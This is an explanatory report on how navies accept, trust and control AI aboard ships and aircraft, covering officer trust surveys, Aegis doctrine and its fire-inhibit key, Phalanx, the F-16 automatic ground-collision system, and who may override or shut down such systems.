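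The Navy took a risk with its littoral combat ships, ordering these small warships while much of their interchangeable equipment for hunting mines and submarines was still unfinished. It gave up on the submarine-hunting package in 2022 and retired one of the ships, Sioux City, less than five years after commissioning it. The Navy is taking a similar risk with its new uncrewed vessels, buying the hulls now and adding containers of equipment later, without yet knowing how well the two will work together. A failure would cost less this time, because these vessels are far cheaper and need no crew of their own.

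These cases conflict less than they seem to. The trucks used mature technology against a danger that everyone could measure, and soldiers could see what the armour did. A trained recogniser can look just as finished and still fail on a new coast. Buying quickly is easiest to justify when the design is already proven, the need is immediate, and any mistake will show up quickly and do little harm. The patrol vessel's navigation system is better proven than its recogniser.

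### Which shortcuts can be undone

An interim approval is easy to reverse if it has an end date and somebody reviews what happened while it was in force. Otherwise, units come to depend on the system and renewal becomes routine. A navy that has leased three vessels can return them if the software performs poorly. Operators can go back to an earlier software version if someone has kept it and it still works with the rest of the ship. A narrow operating envelope can also be reversed safely, because the fleet can start the patrol vessel in open water by day and widen the limits as evidence comes in.

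Hardware is much harder to change. If the emergency stop needs its own thermal camera, engineers can add one to a drawing in an afternoon, but after production they would have to refit 30 hulls from three shipyards. The contract is nearly as hard to change. A service that did not secure access to test data and software interfaces before signing will have to negotiate for them later, when it already depends on the supplier.

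Some tests also lose their value if they come late. A baseline trial of the original software is impossible once the supplier has replaced that version and nobody has kept a copy. If the enemy captures a hastily fielded vessel, it can learn the weaknesses of the vessel's recogniser, which every vessel with the same model shares. A later review cannot undo a collision that kills a fishing crew, so a programme manager with time for only one thorough test before the first patrol should probably run it in crowded water at night.

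## What does a commander's judgement add to formal acceptance?

A commander's judgement enters the formal process when someone states an urgent need, when officials accept the remaining risk, and when a unit decides whether to use what it has received. In the running example, these tasks fall to three people. The fleet commander asks for a patrol vessel within six months. A senior officer speaks for the fleet when the programme executive officer formally accepts the risk of a collision. The captain of the destroyer that receives the vessel's reports decides each night how far to rely on them.

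### What each of them can refuse

The fleet commander can decide not to request a system, or can request something narrower. The programme office can meet a request for "an uncrewed vessel in six months" with a vessel whose recognition software nobody has tried in local waters. The commander could instead ask for a way to tell warships from trawlers in a particular strait by spring, and a patrol aircraft might do that better than an uncrewed vessel. But people above the fleet commander control the budget and the policy on autonomous weapons, and others choose the product.

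The officer who represents the users can block acceptance of a Serious or High risk by withholding agreement. The safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires this representative to be at a level equivalent to the official who accepts the risk. For a Serious risk, that official is the programme executive officer, so the destroyer's captain is far too junior to be the representative. The officer who agrees may not have stood a night watch for fifteen years. By the time agreement is sought, the designers have fixed the hull, the sensors and most of the software, so the representative can only agree, ask for more safeguards or withhold agreement until more tests are done.

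The captain can ignore the recogniser's labels or send a helicopter to check them, but can't take the vessel outside its approved operating envelope, turn on an unapproved weapon mode, or change the software. A superior can order the captain to use the vessel within its approved limits. The captain may object, but usually has to obey a lawful order.

### What commanders and testers know

Captains know how tired their crews are. John Babick's *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* describes sailors who work six hours on and six hours off for weeks. Captains also know that the local fishermen turn off their transponders near the border, or that the enemy jams radios before an attack. And they know the risk of going without the new system. If the patrol vessel stays in port, a helicopter crew may have to fly within range of enemy missiles to look at the same ships.

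The testers know that the recogniser found 90% of the warships in stored pictures, that nobody has tried it in fog, and that the supplier retrained it after the last trial. A captain can't learn any of this by watching the recogniser work for a week.

Some dangers become clear only when someone combines the two kinds of knowledge. Suppose the safety case relies on sailors to check every warship alarm, and the captain knows that the ship's two best radar operators leave next month. Each fact seems harmless to the person who knows it.

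Crews also find uses that engineers did not expect. Richards recounts that Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said this had happened with the Replicator project's drones. But nobody will have tested such uses beforehand.

Several documents should carry this knowledge from testers to commanders. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US Army testers wrote short "capabilities and limitations" reports on equipment that went to troops before full testing. The Navy's operational testers write similar quick assessments. For onboard AI, such a report should give the software version, the number of trials in each condition, the failures, and the untested conditions. A captain learns much more from "Gave way correctly in all 299 daylight encounters; not tested in fog" than from "over 99% reliable". The report should also expire when the supplier changes the model.

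Less knowledge passes from the fleet to the testers. According to Richards, the Government Accountability Office found in January 2026 that the fleet organisations responsible for ship operations took part inconsistently in planning operational tests. If nobody from the fleet helps plan a test, the testers may never hear about the transponders. Commanders can help afterwards by recording each time the crew disagreed with the system and which was right, which gives the testers cases they did not think to stage.

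### Babick's demands for a destroyer

Babick, a retired naval officer, writes from the position of a destroyer's executive officer (XO), the second-in-command. His first demand is that onboard AI run on the ship's own hardware, because satellite links fail, an enemy may jam them, and a ship that transmits can give away its position. This demand suits his employer, EdgeRunner, which sells AI that runs without a network connection. It is still sound, since a warship may have to stay silent for days.

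He wants the AI to have a job with clear limits. It could spot recurring faults in the ship's maintenance records, summarise logs, help junior officers study, or find the right damage-control instructions while a compartment floods. For damage control it should draw only on approved manuals, because the crew could lose the ship by following a plausible procedure that a language model made up. He also wants the crew to be able to trace each recommendation to its source and see how uncertain it is. If the AI fails, the watch should be able to notice. It must not destabilise the ship's networks, and it should measurably reduce the crew's work.

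Babick worries most about a crew that can no longer work without the AI. He compares this with satellite navigation, which weakened sailors' ability to navigate by the stars within a generation. Before a tool is fielded, he would have the executive officer ask what manual process remains if it fails, whether sailors have trained to work without it, and whether the crew still has the knowledge itself or now relies on the tool for it.

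These questions suit maintenance and record-keeping better than missile defence. A drill without the automatic defences would show how many missiles the crew could stop by hand, which a captain ought to know, but training could never raise that number enough. The fallback for missile defence has to be a second automatic system or a decision to stay out of range.

### A short acceptance check

Babick's demands can be turned into six questions that a captain could work through in a few days.

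| Question | What the captain asks to see | The patrol vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work when the link drops? | A run with all outside communications off | Navigation does. The recogniser keeps running, but its reports can't reach the destroyer |
| Where do its limits lie, and what enforces them? | The tested conditions and any limits in the software | Navigation can stay in open water. Nobody has tried the recogniser on local boats |
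| Can the watch see what a report rests on? | The picture, the radar track and a confidence figure that testers have checked | Yes, if the link can carry pictures |
| Does the watch notice a failure? | A trial in which someone covers the camera without warning | Unknown until the crew tries it |
| Can the crew do the job without it? | A night watch with the system off | Yes, but the destroyer's own sensors cover less sea |
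| Does it save more work than it makes? | Hours of work with and without it | It depends on what the crew has to check |

In the earlier case of 1,000 contacts, ten of them warships, the recogniser raises about 25 alarms, nine of them correct. If a sailor needs two minutes to check each contact, checking all 25 alarms takes 50 minutes. The tenth warship is among the 975 contacts that the recogniser labelled as something else, and checking all of those would take more than 32 hours. So the captain has time to have every alarm checked, but can't treat the absence of an alarm as proof that no warship is there.

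Given these answers, a sensible captain would accept the navigation system for open water in daylight. The recogniser could suggest which contacts to look at first, while the crew kept watching the area with the destroyer's own sensors. The captain would ask the testers for trials with local boats before relying on the recogniser further. A check this short can reveal problems in how the crew and machine work together, but it can't measure a failure rate, so it supplements the formal tests.

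### What makes officers trust AI

The check is useful only if captains are willing to act on a bad result. Surveys provide some evidence of whether they are, but most concern hypothetical systems.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, where the services educate many of their future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a war against a major power and rated their trust in it each time from one to five. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, so Lushenko could estimate how much each feature changed trust on average. His earlier article on the survey, Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, says that nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, producing more than 800 ratings.

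He converted the ratings to a scale from zero to one. The last column below converts the effects back.

| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust (0 to 1) | Points on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most civilian casualties | 0–2 casualties | −0.31 | −1.2 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 | +0.4 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with a human | −0.09 | −0.4 |
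| Used to collect intelligence | Used for strikes | +0.07 | +0.3 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 | +0.2 |

Harm to civilians mattered nearly three times as much as precision. It made no clear difference whether the technology was on the ground, in the air or in space, or whether a rival such as China had adopted it too.

The officers in this experiment were told how many civilians the technology would harm, which no real commander knows in advance. A captain deciding whether to accept a recogniser has only test results and has to guess at the harm. Lushenko presents the survey as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenario described the army adopting a technology in a large war, so the answers may be better evidence of how officers judge equipment than of how they would advise a president. The survey also used a convenience sample, and nobody answered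 under stress or short of sleep.

In November 2023 Lushenko ran the experiment with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did, and they were more willing to work with a less accurate system, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. They are also closer in age than the senior officers to the people who will supervise such systems.

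In an essay from the same month, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warned that officers can approve technology they don't trust. A commander's signature is therefore weak evidence that the commander trusts the system.

A Finnish survey reached a similar result. For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 officers on the Finnish general staff course between 2023 and 2025, 69% of those invited. Many wrote that they could rely on an AI-made picture of the battlefield only if they understood how the system worked and it had performed well in tests and in practice. By autumn 2025, most answers favoured using AI as widely as possible, partly because limits would give an adversary the advantage. Competition may make officers want a system more without increasing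 their trust in it.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) observed what people did as well as what they said. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. They could change each answer after receiving advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

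The two groups' average trust in AI was almost the same, at 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from zero to one. But testing made more difference to the cadets, who changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% of the time when they described it as still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. The paper's summary tables give higher overall rates for both groups, so the contrast between the groups is more dependable than the percentages. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference to the cadets.

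This result suggests that officers will heed a capabilities and limitations report, which is encouraging for anyone who writes one. But the researchers set the description and the correctness of the advice at random, so the "extensively tested" label was no guide to whether the advice was right, and the cadets trusted it anyway. A supplier's flattering summary might sway a captain just as easily, so the report should come from the independent tester.

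Kahn and colleagues also note that simplistic or confusing explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. Babick's demand for transparency therefore needs to be met carefully. A camera picture that a sailor can compare with the system's label is probably safer than a paragraph of AI-generated explanation.

### What Chinese military writers say

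Most of the public evidence about China is official writing about how far commanders should trust AI. An article in PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), argued that AI lacks human creativity and must remain a tool under human judgement. The PLA prefers a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). A study guide from the Royal Australian Air Force says Chinese military publications consistently take this position, leaving responsibility and the final decision with human commanders.

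The translator's notes to *PLA Daily translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* explain that the newspaper's editors check its contents against military and party positions. Chinese military writers also tend to raise a worry by summarising what Western scholars think, because recommending policy is left to the party. An article that praises human judgement may therefore reflect the writer's real doubts about the technology or simply repeat the approved view, and it can't show whether a destroyer captain trusts the ship's software.

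Other sources describe more enthusiasm within the PLA. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* found that PLA media and researchers expect generative AI to help commanders make decisions, though they acknowledge its risks. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examined what the PLA is trying to buy and found interest in decision-support systems, including some that would process huge amounts of public data for strategic decisions. The PLA can buy such systems and still leave final decisions to commanders, but then it needs commanders it trusts.

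That trust seems scarce in China. Five of the six men whom Xi Jinping appointed to the country's top military commission in 2022 have gone, according to War on the Rocks, which treats the purges and the turn to AI as two signs of Xi's doubts about his army. Nouwens's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* discusses AI-enabled command as a possible way to bypass disloyal officers. The software would then protect the leadership against its commanders, whereas the American debate treats the commander's judgement as a protection against bad software.

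The Australian guide adds that political pressure distorts the data the AI depends on. If units report every exercise as a success, a planning system that learns from those reports will recommend attacks that the units can't carry out. An experienced commander might recognise this, but that helps only if the commander can safely say so.

### Should the person who bears the consequences decide?

Babick argues that an officer who accepts a machine's recommendation is fully responsible for the outcome, so the officer must have the final say. The argument is strong aboard a destroyer, where the captain shares the crew's danger and has good reason to ask hard questions about the software.

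The argument is weaker for the patrol vessel, because a collision could kill fishermen while the captain risks only a career, and a capture would expose every vessel with the same recogniser. It therefore supports a captain's power to use a system less than the approval allows, but gives much less support to using it more, because other people would bear much of the added risk.

Even people who bear the danger can be too cautious. In the 1920s Captain Joseph Reeves sped up flying from the experimental carrier USS Langley and changed how it loaded its deck, although aviators thought his methods dangerous. Richards writes that the lessons became foundations of American carrier operations. But unlike a crash on Langley's deck, which was immediately obvious, a recogniser's mislabelling of ships can go unnoticed for weeks.

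Commanders also face pressure from above. A captain who turns down a system that the defence secretary wants in service may be passed over at the next promotion board, and a policy that counts delay as a risk makes refusal harder still. Captains can protect themselves somewhat by writing down their grounds for refusal before the vessel arrives, so that nobody can call those grounds an excuse later. They can also limit a system's use instead of rejecting it, which is easier to defend. Neither helps much if a superior overrules them, though the written record would show who did so. We can't tell from the surveys how often captains would give way, because the respondents weren't under this pressure.

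Enthusiasm is harder to spot, since it feels like good judgement to the person who has it. A crew that has waited a year for new equipment wants it to work. It is somewhat reassuring that the war-college officers were fairly discriminating, but they had not spent a year asking for the technology they were surveyed about. To guard against enthusiasm, a captain could ask sailors from another ship to run the six-question check, and could compare the vessel's reports with those from the old patrol routine over the same week.

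A good record in easy conditions may mislead a commander more than anything else, because it looks like evidence that the system is reliable. Suppose the vessel has 40 encounters in its first two months and no failures. Even if all 40 were representative, the navigation software could still fail in up to 7% of encounters. The crew will also have got used to trusting it and being right, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people over-rely more on automation that is constantly accurate than on automation whose accuracy varies. The remedy is to relax each limit only when the record in the conditions it covers supports doing so. If 38 of the 40 encounters happened in clear daylight, only two provide evidence about fog and darkness, and two successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%.

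## Who may override, restrict or shut down AI on a crewed ship or aircraft?

The captain of a warship may overrule the AI aboard, limit what it does or switch it off. The captain or a regulation gives parts of that power to other crew members, and commanders ashore can narrow it. On an aircraft, designers have to decide much of this in advance, because a pilot may have only a second or two to object.

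### The captain and the watch

The U.S. Navy's *The Commanding Officer* (2002), a chapter of its regulations, makes a captain's responsibility for the ship "absolute" unless a competent authority relieves the captain of it. Captains may delegate authority to subordinates but remain responsible. The chapter also applies, where relevant, to aircraft commanders.

These regulations do not mention AI, but they do cover harbour pilots, who may know more than the captain. A pilot is "merely an adviser", so the captain and the watch stay responsible for navigation while the pilot is aboard, except in the Panama Canal, where the pilot controls the ship's movements. If the destroyer in the running example used the patrol vessel's navigation software, its captain could treat the software much like a harbour pilot. The captain could follow or overrule it, and would be responsible for the ship either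 way.

Two officers exercise most of the captain's authority from hour to hour. The tactical action officer directs the fight from the combat information center, the room that holds the radar and weapon consoles. The officer of the deck runs the ship from the bridge. Under the U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 3120.32D* (2012), a manual on how ships organise their crews, the tactical action officer is responsible for the safe operation of the combat systems. With the captain's authorisation, this officer also directs the weapons and can tell the officer of the deck to manoeuvre. *Division Officer Training*, a set of Navy training notes, adds that captains always designate tactical action officers in writing and usually give them authority to release weapons.

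The officer of the deck must decline a manoeuvre ordered by the tactical action officer if it could put the ship in immediate danger, and must tell the captain at once. Suppose the combat system recommends a sharp turn to give a launcher a clear shot, and the tactical action officer orders it. If the turn would take the destroyer across a tanker's bow, the officer of the deck must refuse, whether a person or a program proposed it. When the captain is absent in an emergency, the executive officer can also direct the tactical action officer, and must take over from that officer if the executive officer judges it necessary.

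The manual is stricter about switching equipment off. The watch officer in the combat information center may not let anyone deliberately disable a radar without the captain's permission. A sailor who suspects that bad radar data is confusing the recogniser can disregard its labels, but can't turn off the radar without that permission.

The ship's readiness also determines who is there to step in. In ordinary peacetime cruising, nobody mans the weapons. At heightened readiness, sailors man some of them for long periods, and at general quarters they man all of them. Navigation software may run in all three conditions, but people must be at the consoles to supervise weapon automation.

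The Royal Navy divides the work in a similar way. Under the King's Regulations, the captain is responsible for the ship's safety and fighting efficiency. A principal warfare officer directs the fight from the operations room, and an officer of the watch controls the ship's movements, both on the captain's authority.

### What commanders above the ship can reserve

Higher commanders limit the use of force through rules of engagement. They can reserve the decision to use a certain weapon for themselves, or require their approval for each attack on a class of targets. They also issue weapon-control orders for air defence. Under "weapons free", units may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a formal order.

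US commanders can't take away a ship's right and duty to defend itself. The regulations on command describe this duty as particularly important. Under the same regulations, a captain who departs from orders does so on his or her own responsibility and must immediately report it to the officer who gave the orders.

A higher commander's order restricts the software only once someone aboard changes its settings to match. Suppose a force commander changes the order from "free" to "tight", and a destroyer's crew takes ten minutes to replace an automatic rule written for "free". During those ten minutes, the software still follows the old order. The captain can prevent this by suspending automatic firing before changing the rules.

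### Aegis and its rules

Aegis is the fullest example of how a crew can control automated weapons. The main public account of how crews use it is Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). Scharre watched Captain Peter Galluch and a team of sailors run mock engagements in a simulator.

A computer program called Command and Decision controls the radar and weapons according to rules that the crew enters in advance, which the Navy calls "doctrine". An invented example is "If a track is flying towards the ship at more than 500 knots, below 200 feet and within 15 miles, engage it automatically." *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a military specification, describes the general function, in which operators enter doctrine by hand to select and adjust the combat system's automated reactions.

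Each statement applies one of four settings.

| Setting | What the software does | What the crew does before a shot |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the tracks and helps aim the weapon | Works through each step and fires |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the firing solution | Decides and fires |
| Auto SM | Prepares more of the engagement | Takes a positive action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any threat that fits the rule | Nothing further, once it has enabled the weapons |

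A captain can mix the settings, for example using Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles. Aegis in Auto-Special is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. In the demonstration, the crew took less than a minute to fire in manual mode and less than half as long in Semi-Auto. In Auto-Special, the missiles launched within a few seconds.

Galluch was content to fight one or two threats manually. He worried about several missiles arriving from different directions while a watch of ten or twelve people was already controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and firing at small boats. For that situation, crews prepare "saturation" doctrine, a set of rules that the captain can activate with one button.

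Months before a deployment, the officers and senior enlisted sailors who run Aegis form a doctrine review board, which studies the region and the likely threats and recommends rules to the captain. The captain approves the rules, and only the captain may activate them, unless the captain has delegated in writing that authority to the tactical action officer. Galluch told Scharre that he had sailed in the Gulf for months at a time with doctrine tested and ready but not active.

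### How the crew stops Aegis

No weapon on the ship can fire unless someone has inserted a key in the Fire Inhibit Switch and turned it. While the key is in its safe position, no voltage reaches the weapons, whatever command the software sends. When the ship reaches a new region, the crew leaves the key in this position and tests its doctrine against real air traffic. If a rule would make the system fire at an airliner on its normal route, the crew finds out without launching anything.

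In the simulator, the tactical action officer kept the key in the safe position until Galluch ordered it turned, and returned it to that position after each shot. He did this even when Auto-Special was active. In a final run, the crew let the software launch a missile, then destroyed it in flight by pressing a button.

The doctrine statements are restrictions, the destruct button overrides a single shot, and the key shuts down all firing. The destruct button works only in the seconds before the missile reaches its target. Turning the key off protects against mistaken shots but also blocks shots needed to save the ship, so a tactical action officer under attack has a strong reason to leave it on.

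Scharre's account rests largely on one captain, who had 18 years' experience when he took command, and on a demonstration that his team had prepared. It is good evidence of how the Navy intends crews to use Aegis, but weaker evidence of how a tired crew behaves under repeated attack.

### The Phalanx gun

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that shoots at missiles that have got past a ship's other defences and are within about a mile. Its radar detects an approaching object, and its software calculates from the object's speed and course whether it threatens the ship. If so, the gun fires and corrects its aim by tracking its own bullets. In automatic mode Phalanx does all of this by itself. In manual mode it prepares the shot, but an operator must press the firing button. An operator can also order it to hold fire.

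A missile flying at 600 knots covers a nautical mile in six seconds, so the captain can exercise control more usefully beforehand, by deciding whether to allow automatic mode and with which ships nearby. In February 1991, the frigate Jarrett had its Phalanx gun set to acquire targets automatically while Iraq was firing missiles at the battleship Missouri. Missouri launched chaff, strips of material that confuse radar, and Jarrett's gun fired at the chaff and hit Missouri. Blocking the gun from firing in Missouri's direction would have prevented this but left a gap through which a missile could reach Jarrett.

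### What changes when the classifier is learned

Phalanx relies on fixed rules, and Aegis mostly does too. Galluch's review board can read a rule about speed and height, debate it and change it. If the rule would match a local airliner, the board can see which number to change.

Suppose a learned classifier rates a track 0.93 for "missile", and the captain has allowed automatic fire above 0.90. The captain chose the threshold but can't see which features of the track produced the score. After the supplier retrains the model, the same track might score 0.88, and the system would no longer fire on it automatically even though the captain hadn't changed the threshold.

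A crew could still control such a system from outside. The crew could run the classifier for a week with the key in the safe position and record every track the system would have fired on. They would have to repeat this after each update, because an update can change the model's behaviour on tracks that nobody expected it to affect.

Designers can also choose which kind of mistake the classifier can cause. If the learned model can only block shots that the fixed rules have already called for, it can never start an attack that the captain's rules forbid, but its errors will let some missiles through. If the model can add targets that the rules would have ignored, its errors can kill people in an airliner. A captain off a busy coast in peacetime should prefer the first design. In a war far from civilian traffic, a captain may worry more about the model mistaking a missile for an airliner.

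### When the machine takes control from the pilot

A fighter pilot who pulls too hard in a turn can faint and be unable to respond to a warning. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force began fielding on F-16s in 2014, therefore takes control of the aircraft. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover immediately, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the recovery would only just clear the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

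A conscious pilot can cancel the recovery with a switch on the control stick. If the pilot does nothing, the aircraft recovers automatically, a default the designers chose for pilots who can't act. By contrast, if nobody acts on a ship with the Aegis key in its safe position, nothing fires.

By the early 2020s the Air Force and Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer, credited the system with saving about a dozen F-16s and their pilots. Over Arizona in 2016, a student pilot fainted and his aircraft dived faster than sound while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive roughly 3,000 feet above the ground. Nobody can prove that every one of these pilots would otherwise have crashed, but in cases like this one there is little doubt.

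Pilots were wary of the system at first because they fly low on purpose, and a needless climb in combat could expose them to enemy fire. In response, the designers ranked preventing crashes below doing no harm and keeping out of the pilot's way. They set the system to act later than an alert pilot would, because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. They accepted that it may therefore fail to prevent a crash that an earlier recovery would have avoided. Air Force researchers who surveyed F-16 pilots after the system entered service found that stories of crashes it had prevented raised pilots' trust, while worries about unwanted recoveries lowered it.

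The same idea would be harder to use on a destroyer. Software on a fighter can wait until the last second or two to take over because the aircraft can pull up almost at once, and by then any pilot trying to avoid a crash would already have acted. A destroyer turns slowly, so software would have to take over while a competent officer might still be planning a turn. The other ship may also change course in response. An alarm that the officer must acknowledge would probably be a better design than automatic takeover.

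### Duties to build in a way to stop

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that can't stay within its commander's limits of time and area to end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions off and a display that shows which actions they have to take, which the system will take, and the system's status.

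These rules cover only weapons, not the destroyer's steering software. The Pentagon's broader ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, do apply to it. They require the Pentagon's AI to be "governable", which means engineers must make it possible to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. A switch alone does not satisfy this, because someone must first be able to tell that the system has gone wrong.

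The directive also guards against too much caution, stating that minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. A weapon that shut itself down at every doubtful reading would be safe but of no use to the ship. The overdue revision of the directive could change the required balance between safety and usefulness. The Congressional Research Service notes that the defence secretary must tell Congress about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons.

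International commitments are looser. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States issued in November 2023, is not legally binding. It asks states to have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it.

The September 2026 text from the UN talks refers to human control and judgement, but it is also non-binding, so it can't oblige any navy to install an off switch. Earlier drafts listed ways to exercise that control, including limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an attack.

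### Human judgement or human control?

The United States uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while many campaigners and some governments want "meaningful human control". Neither phrase has an agreed definition, according to Just Security, and a 2016 US statement said the US phrase was deliberately vague.

The U.S. government argues that the right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon and the situation. Its 2018 paper for the UN talks, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, gives the examples of Phalanx, Aegis and the land-based air-defence system Patriot. These can strike an incoming missile far faster and more accurately than a gunner could by hand, so the government argues that less human involvement may be more appropriate. It expects more such situations as the technology improves.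 In its view, people exercise judgement when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, even if nobody controls it by hand.

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and campaigner against autonomous weapons, objects that a person who can only veto the machine's choice doesn't have meaningful control. He told Army Technology that humans must deliberate on the legitimacy of potential targets "for every attack before firing on them". He worries that with only a veto, the attack goes ahead by default if the operator is distracted and doesn't respond.

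The disagreement is over whether a decision made in advance can count as a decision about a particular attack. Galluch wants a conscious decision behind every shot, and he thinks the captain's choice to activate a rule counts as one. Sharkey's standard would rule out Auto-Special even against a salvo of missiles, unless someone had time to consider each missile. Applied strictly, it could let a crew die to protect missiles with nobody in them. The American standard, by contrast, is so loose that almost any level of involvement can be called appropriate, and it is hard to say which weapon would fail it.

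Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) try to make meaningful control specific enough to apply. They want people to act as a fail-safe against malfunctions, remain accountable, and make the moral decisions about force. They propose "if-then" rules in which the "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon works, and the "then" part sets the control required. They adapt a five-step scale from Sharkey that runs from a person choosing each target to a weapon acting without supervision. Aegis's Manual mode is at the end of such a scale with the most human control, and its Auto-Special mode is one step from the other end.

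A doctrine review board could apply rules of this kind, for example by allowing Auto-Special against missiles over open sea but requiring a person to approve every shot at an aircraft. Getting navies to agree on the "then" part would be harder, since each would want exceptions for the weapons it already owns.

Human control can also involve more than pressing a button. *Human-Machine Interfaces* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists limits on the weapon's parameters, limits on the environment where people use it, and human-machine interaction during use. Aegis crews use all three when they write the rules, choose when and where to activate them, and keep a hand on the key.

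That combination makes Aegis a poor precedent for weapons that search for and attack targets on their own. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre says an equivalent offensive weapon would be an Aegis ship set to Auto-Special and pointed at enemy territory with its crew gone. Such a ship would run the same software with nobody aboard to turn the key.

### How a shutdown works

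A shutdown control has to work even when the AI has failed. A touchscreen "off" button may not work if the computer running the screen freezes. A safer design puts a physical switch between the AI's computer and the equipment, so opening the switch blocks the AI's commands even if the computer keeps sending them. The Aegis key blocks commands to weapons in this way.

The equipment then needs a safe state to fall back to. For a gun, that is usually "don't fire", but for steering, no single state is always safe. A destroyer that stops its engines in a shipping lane becomes an obstacle, and one that holds its course may hit something. The software could keep the last safe course, sound an alarm and wait for a sailor to take the wheel. This might take 20 seconds, and at 15 knots the ship would travel about 150 metres in that time, so the captain should have a sailor standing by in narrow waters.

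The crew must also know who or what has control. In August 2017 the destroyer John S. McCain hit a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew had accidentally moved the steering from one touchscreen console to another, and the helmsman believed the ship had lost steering, although it still worked. No AI was at fault, but shutting down an AI system could cause the same confusion if control passed to a console the crew didn't expect.

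A rarely used switch may break without anyone noticing. Suppose a shutdown relay develops a hidden fault once in five years on average. If the crew tests it once a year, it will be broken about 9% of the time. Monthly tests cut this to less than 1%. The test can also give sailors practice if they steer by hand for the rest of the watch.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that having a person somewhere in the process does not guarantee human authority. They say people must be able to reject the AI's output without stopping the rest of the work, and to trace which model and data produced it. Doubtful cases should go to a more senior person, and no output should trigger an attack by itself. The paper is conceptual and concerns AI that supports commanders. Its rules make sense there, but the rule against automatic attacks would forbid Auto-Special.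 Wei and Shu also say designers should provide a reduced mode for when the model is unavailable, because a system that simply stops may be safe but prevents the mission from continuing.

### The battle-short switch

Some military equipment has a battle-short switch, which keeps it running when a safety cut-out would otherwise shut it down. A generator or radar transmitter, for example, normally turns itself off when it overheats, but in battle, losing power could be worse than ruining the generator. On US ships the captain normally gives the order to use the switch, and the sailors on watch at the equipment carry it out. The switch can endanger the crew as well as the machine, for instance by bypassing a safeguard against fire.

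An AI system could have a similar bypass. Suppose the destroyer's recogniser turns itself off in fog because nobody has tested it in those conditions. If missiles may be on the way, the captain might reasonably want its guesses anyway, with a warning on the screen. As with the generator, the captain would be accepting a risk to the ship in return for a benefit to the same ship.

A bypass that let the recogniser fire at targets would be different. The limit would then protect people outside the ship, and officials ashore would have approved the weapon on condition that the limit stayed in place. A captain facing destruction might still break the limit in self-defence and report it afterwards, but designers shouldn't make that as easy as flipping a switch. Any bypass should at least end automatically after a set time and leave a record. Navy regulations already treat data from automated logging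 equipment as an official record of the command.

### Who may do what

The table covers American practice. For the battle-short switch, the details vary with the ship and its equipment.

| Action | Who may take it | On what authority | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a turn by the navigation software | Officer of the deck | Navy organisation manual, captain's orders | Remains answerable to the captain |
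| Decline a manoeuvre ordered for the fight | Officer of the deck | Navy organisation manual | Only if it could put the ship in immediate danger; must tell the captain at once |
| Activate Aegis doctrine | Captain, or tactical action officer with written delegation | Captain's command authority | Rules of engagement |
| Block all weapons with the key | Tactical action officer | Captain's delegation | Also blocks shots the ship needs |
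| Narrow what the ship may attack | Higher commander | Rules of engagement, weapon-control orders | Can't remove the ship's self-defence |
| Disable a radar | Captain, or someone with the captain's permission | Navy organisation manual | Systems that use the radar lose its data |
| Cancel an automatic pull-up | Pilot | Design of the aircraft | Pilot must be conscious |
| Bypass equipment cut-outs in battle | Normally the captain | Ship's operating procedures | Risk of damage, fire or injury |
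| Add an autonomous mode that lacks approval | Nobody aboard | Directive 3000.09 | Needs approval from senior Pentagon officials, unless the use is exempt |

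## Who commands an uncrewed vessel when contact is lost?

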